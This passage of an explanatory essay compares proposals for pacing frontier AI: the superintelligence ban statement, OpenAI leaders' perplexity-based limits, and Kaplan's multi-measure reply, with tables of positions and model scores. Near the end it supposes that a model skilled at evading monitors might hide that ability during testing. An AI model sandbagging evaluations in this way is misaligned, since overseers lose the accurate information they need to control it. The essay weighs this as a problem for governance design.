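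They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this a week earlier and published the company's scores. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

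Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measurements but argued that perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit. The table sets out the three positions.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Altman and Brockman | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Harms from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction | People losing control of their future | AI improving itself without human oversight |
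| Evidence that triggers the restriction | None beyond today's concerns | A model reaches an agreed capability limit, measured partly by perplexity | Several measurements, including how well models evade monitoring |
| Response | Nobody develops superintelligence | Labs don't pass the limit | Labs don't pass the limits, and they wait before using new frontier models for AI research |
| Who has to prove their case | Anyone who wants to build it | The lab that wants to go further | The lab, with outside auditors checking its figures |
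| What ends the restriction | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Adequate safeguards, until the next limit | Better understanding and monitoring for each limit, and a set number of days for the wait |

The Statement applies a rule like Wingspread's to one technology and a much larger harm. Its first condition may be impossible to meet in the near future. Scientists would have to agree that something nobody has built will be safe, and people who now put the probability of extinction above 90% would have to be persuaded or outvoted. The Statement doesn't define how "broad" the agreement must be. If nearly everyone must agree, a small group could block a safe system indefinitely, as in the reversed form of the curse. If two-thirds of specialists are enough, someone still has to choose the specialists and hold the vote.

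The second condition answers the demand for consent more directly than either company's proposal. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites polling in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But the Statement doesn't specify which countries' public has to agree. If a worldwide ban ended when Americans changed their minds, most of humanity would have no say.

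Supporters can answer the objection about lost cures by pointing out that the Statement would ban only superintelligence. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute says it expects AI tools to help solve the world's most pressing problems. An enforceable ban would still need to define the line between powerful tools and superintelligence, preferably before anyone trains a model that crosses it.

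Altman and Brockman's limits are closer to Sunstein's narrower rule, since they allow benefits to continue up to each limit. Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is easier to test than whether superintelligence will be safe. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If each of five labs judged its own safeguards, the 67% problem would arise again.

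Kaplan's main criticism is that perplexity measures only the first of the two stages companies use to make models capable. They first train a model to predict text, then reward it for solving problems, a stage known as reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The middle column shows the measure behind perplexity, and the last shows Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

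| Model | Error in predicting text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a lab could easily make its prediction score look worse without weakening the finished model. A limit on the first stage would also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, mentions Anthropic's evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

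These are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. Pachocki hadn't proposed that either, since he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's additional measures also have problems. A model that is good at evading monitors might hide that ability during the test, and the labs would need a rule for cases in which one measure indicates danger and another doesn't. Kaplan also supports having outside auditors work inside each lab, which would at least mean that a company wasn't the only judge of its own results.

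The companies and the signatories also differ over what to do while nobody knows whether safe superintelligence is possible. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic continues to build, though he says it would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Under the Statement, everyone would wait to build superintelligence until they were persuaded that it was safe.

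Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, as slowly as it could without falling behind, even if no one had shown that superintelligence was safe.
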